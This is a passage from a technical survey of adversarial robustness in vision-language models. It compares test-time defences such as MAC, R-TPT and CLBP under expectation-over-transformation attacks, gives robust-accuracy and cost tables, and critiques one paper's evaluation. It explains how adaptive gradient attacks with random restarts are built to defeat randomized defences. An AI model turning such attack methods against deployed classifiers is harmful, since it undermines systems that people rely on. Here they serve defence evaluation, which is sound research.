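$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(D(x;a_i),y\big)$$

Averaging matters because a single draw gives a noisy direction that may work only for the views in that draw. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

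Kim and Um ran an attack of this kind against MAC, and its robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. Even 17.5% may overstate MAC's robustness, because the attack starts from only one random point and crudely approximates the defence's gradient by assuming the defence leaves the image unchanged. R-TPT scores 36.2% in the same comparison, but the attack was built against MAC, so that figure doesn't measure R-TPT's robustness to an attacker who targets it.

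MAC still compares well with TeCoA, a robust encoder. On the same ten datasets, with the same model size and budget, MAC has 58.7% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy, while Li and colleagues' hand-crafted prompts on TeCoA had 32.3% and 10.3%. However, a better attack might show that MAC is the less robust of the two.

The CLBP paper tested both CLBP and R-TPT with EOT, using four draws per attack step. The table below gives robust accuracy in per cent at 1/255. The usual result for R-TPT comes from Zhu and colleagues, and all other results come from the CLBP paper.

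| Defence | Caltech101, usual attack | Caltech101, EOT | DTD, usual attack | DTD, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 86.2 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| CLBP, trained on ImageNet | 86.9 | 73.1 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| CLBP, 16 shots of the test classes | 92.0 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 19.3 |
| TeCoA, hand-crafted prompt | 55.5 | – | 17.6 | – |

TeCoA has no random steps, so an ordinary attack can target the whole model without EOT. R-TPT's accuracy falls below TeCoA's on both datasets, while CLBP's stays above it. The comparison somewhat favours TeCoA because the attack on it used only 10 steps, while the EOT attacks used 100.

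EOT also reverses the apparent benefit of training CLBP on the test classes. On DTD, training on 16 labelled images per class raises its robust accuracy by almost 19 points under the usual attack but lowers it by 9 points under EOT.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* states that its attacks go through the full defence, but its main results are hard to accept given its own numbers. For the 16-shot version on DTD, an EOT attack with only one draw per step cuts accuracy from 57.6% to 22.9%. One draw leaves nothing to average, so an ordinary attack through the full defence, with the same budget and 100 steps, should have done about as well.

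Restarting the ordinary attack from eight random points instead of one also lowers accuracy on pets from 85.2% to 54.9%, so a single run was missing many successful attacks. Mądry and colleagues, however, had found that restarts barely changed the result on simpler networks.

The paper doesn't report an EOT attack on new classes, so CLBP's 54.92% there is not yet comparable with a fixed prompt's robust accuracy. A comparable figure would require running the base-to-new evaluation with EOT, using several restarts and adding draws until accuracy stops falling. Including the hand-crafted prompt with the same 32 views in that evaluation would separate the effect of the learned networks from that of averaging.

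*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing training-free defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *ATAC* (2025) reports that its defence stays somewhat robust when attackers adapt to it, and more so than other test-time defences.

### The price per image

With a fixed prompt, each image needs only one pass through the image encoder, while R-TPT needs 64. Because its prompt changes with each image, R-TPT also has to run the text encoder forwards and backwards for every class name, which on ImageNet means 1,000 names per image. Counterattacks avoid these text-encoder passes but need several passes forwards and backwards through the image encoder.

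Kim and Um measured these costs per image with ViT-B/32, except that TAPT ran on ViT-B/16:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-crafted prompt | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MAC | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| TAPT | 3.57 | 8.87 |
| R-TPT | 6.73 | 1.89 |

Times from different papers aren't comparable, because hardware, batching and the number of views can all affect them. For R-TPT, the published figures are about 0.1 seconds in the CLBP paper, 1.70 in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 6.73 here. The TAPT paper reports an extra 0.10 to 0.17 seconds for its method.

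The easiest way to reduce the time per image is to use fewer views. On UCF101, Sheng and colleagues cut it from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds by using 16 views instead of 64, and robust accuracy fell by only one point. CLBP takes 0.09 seconds with eight views and 0.23 with 32, and its robust accuracy on DTD is almost the same.

In the same R-TPT experiment, tuning an APT prompt on UCF101 with four images per class took 208 seconds. R-TPT can process about 360 images in that time with 64 views per image, or about 1,000 with 16. For more images than that, the fixed prompt takes less time overall, if a robust encoder is already available.

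A fixed prompt is still the sensible choice when the classes are known, labelled images exist and the system handles many images. It also works well when the same image must always get the same answer, or when attackers may learn how the defence works, since an ordinary attack can test it properly. If the classes will change, a hand-crafted prompt on a robust encoder keeps these advantages without the transfer loss. Test-time adaptation makes more sense when the system handles few images from unpredictable tasks, clean accuracy matters most and attackers probably have access only to the public model.
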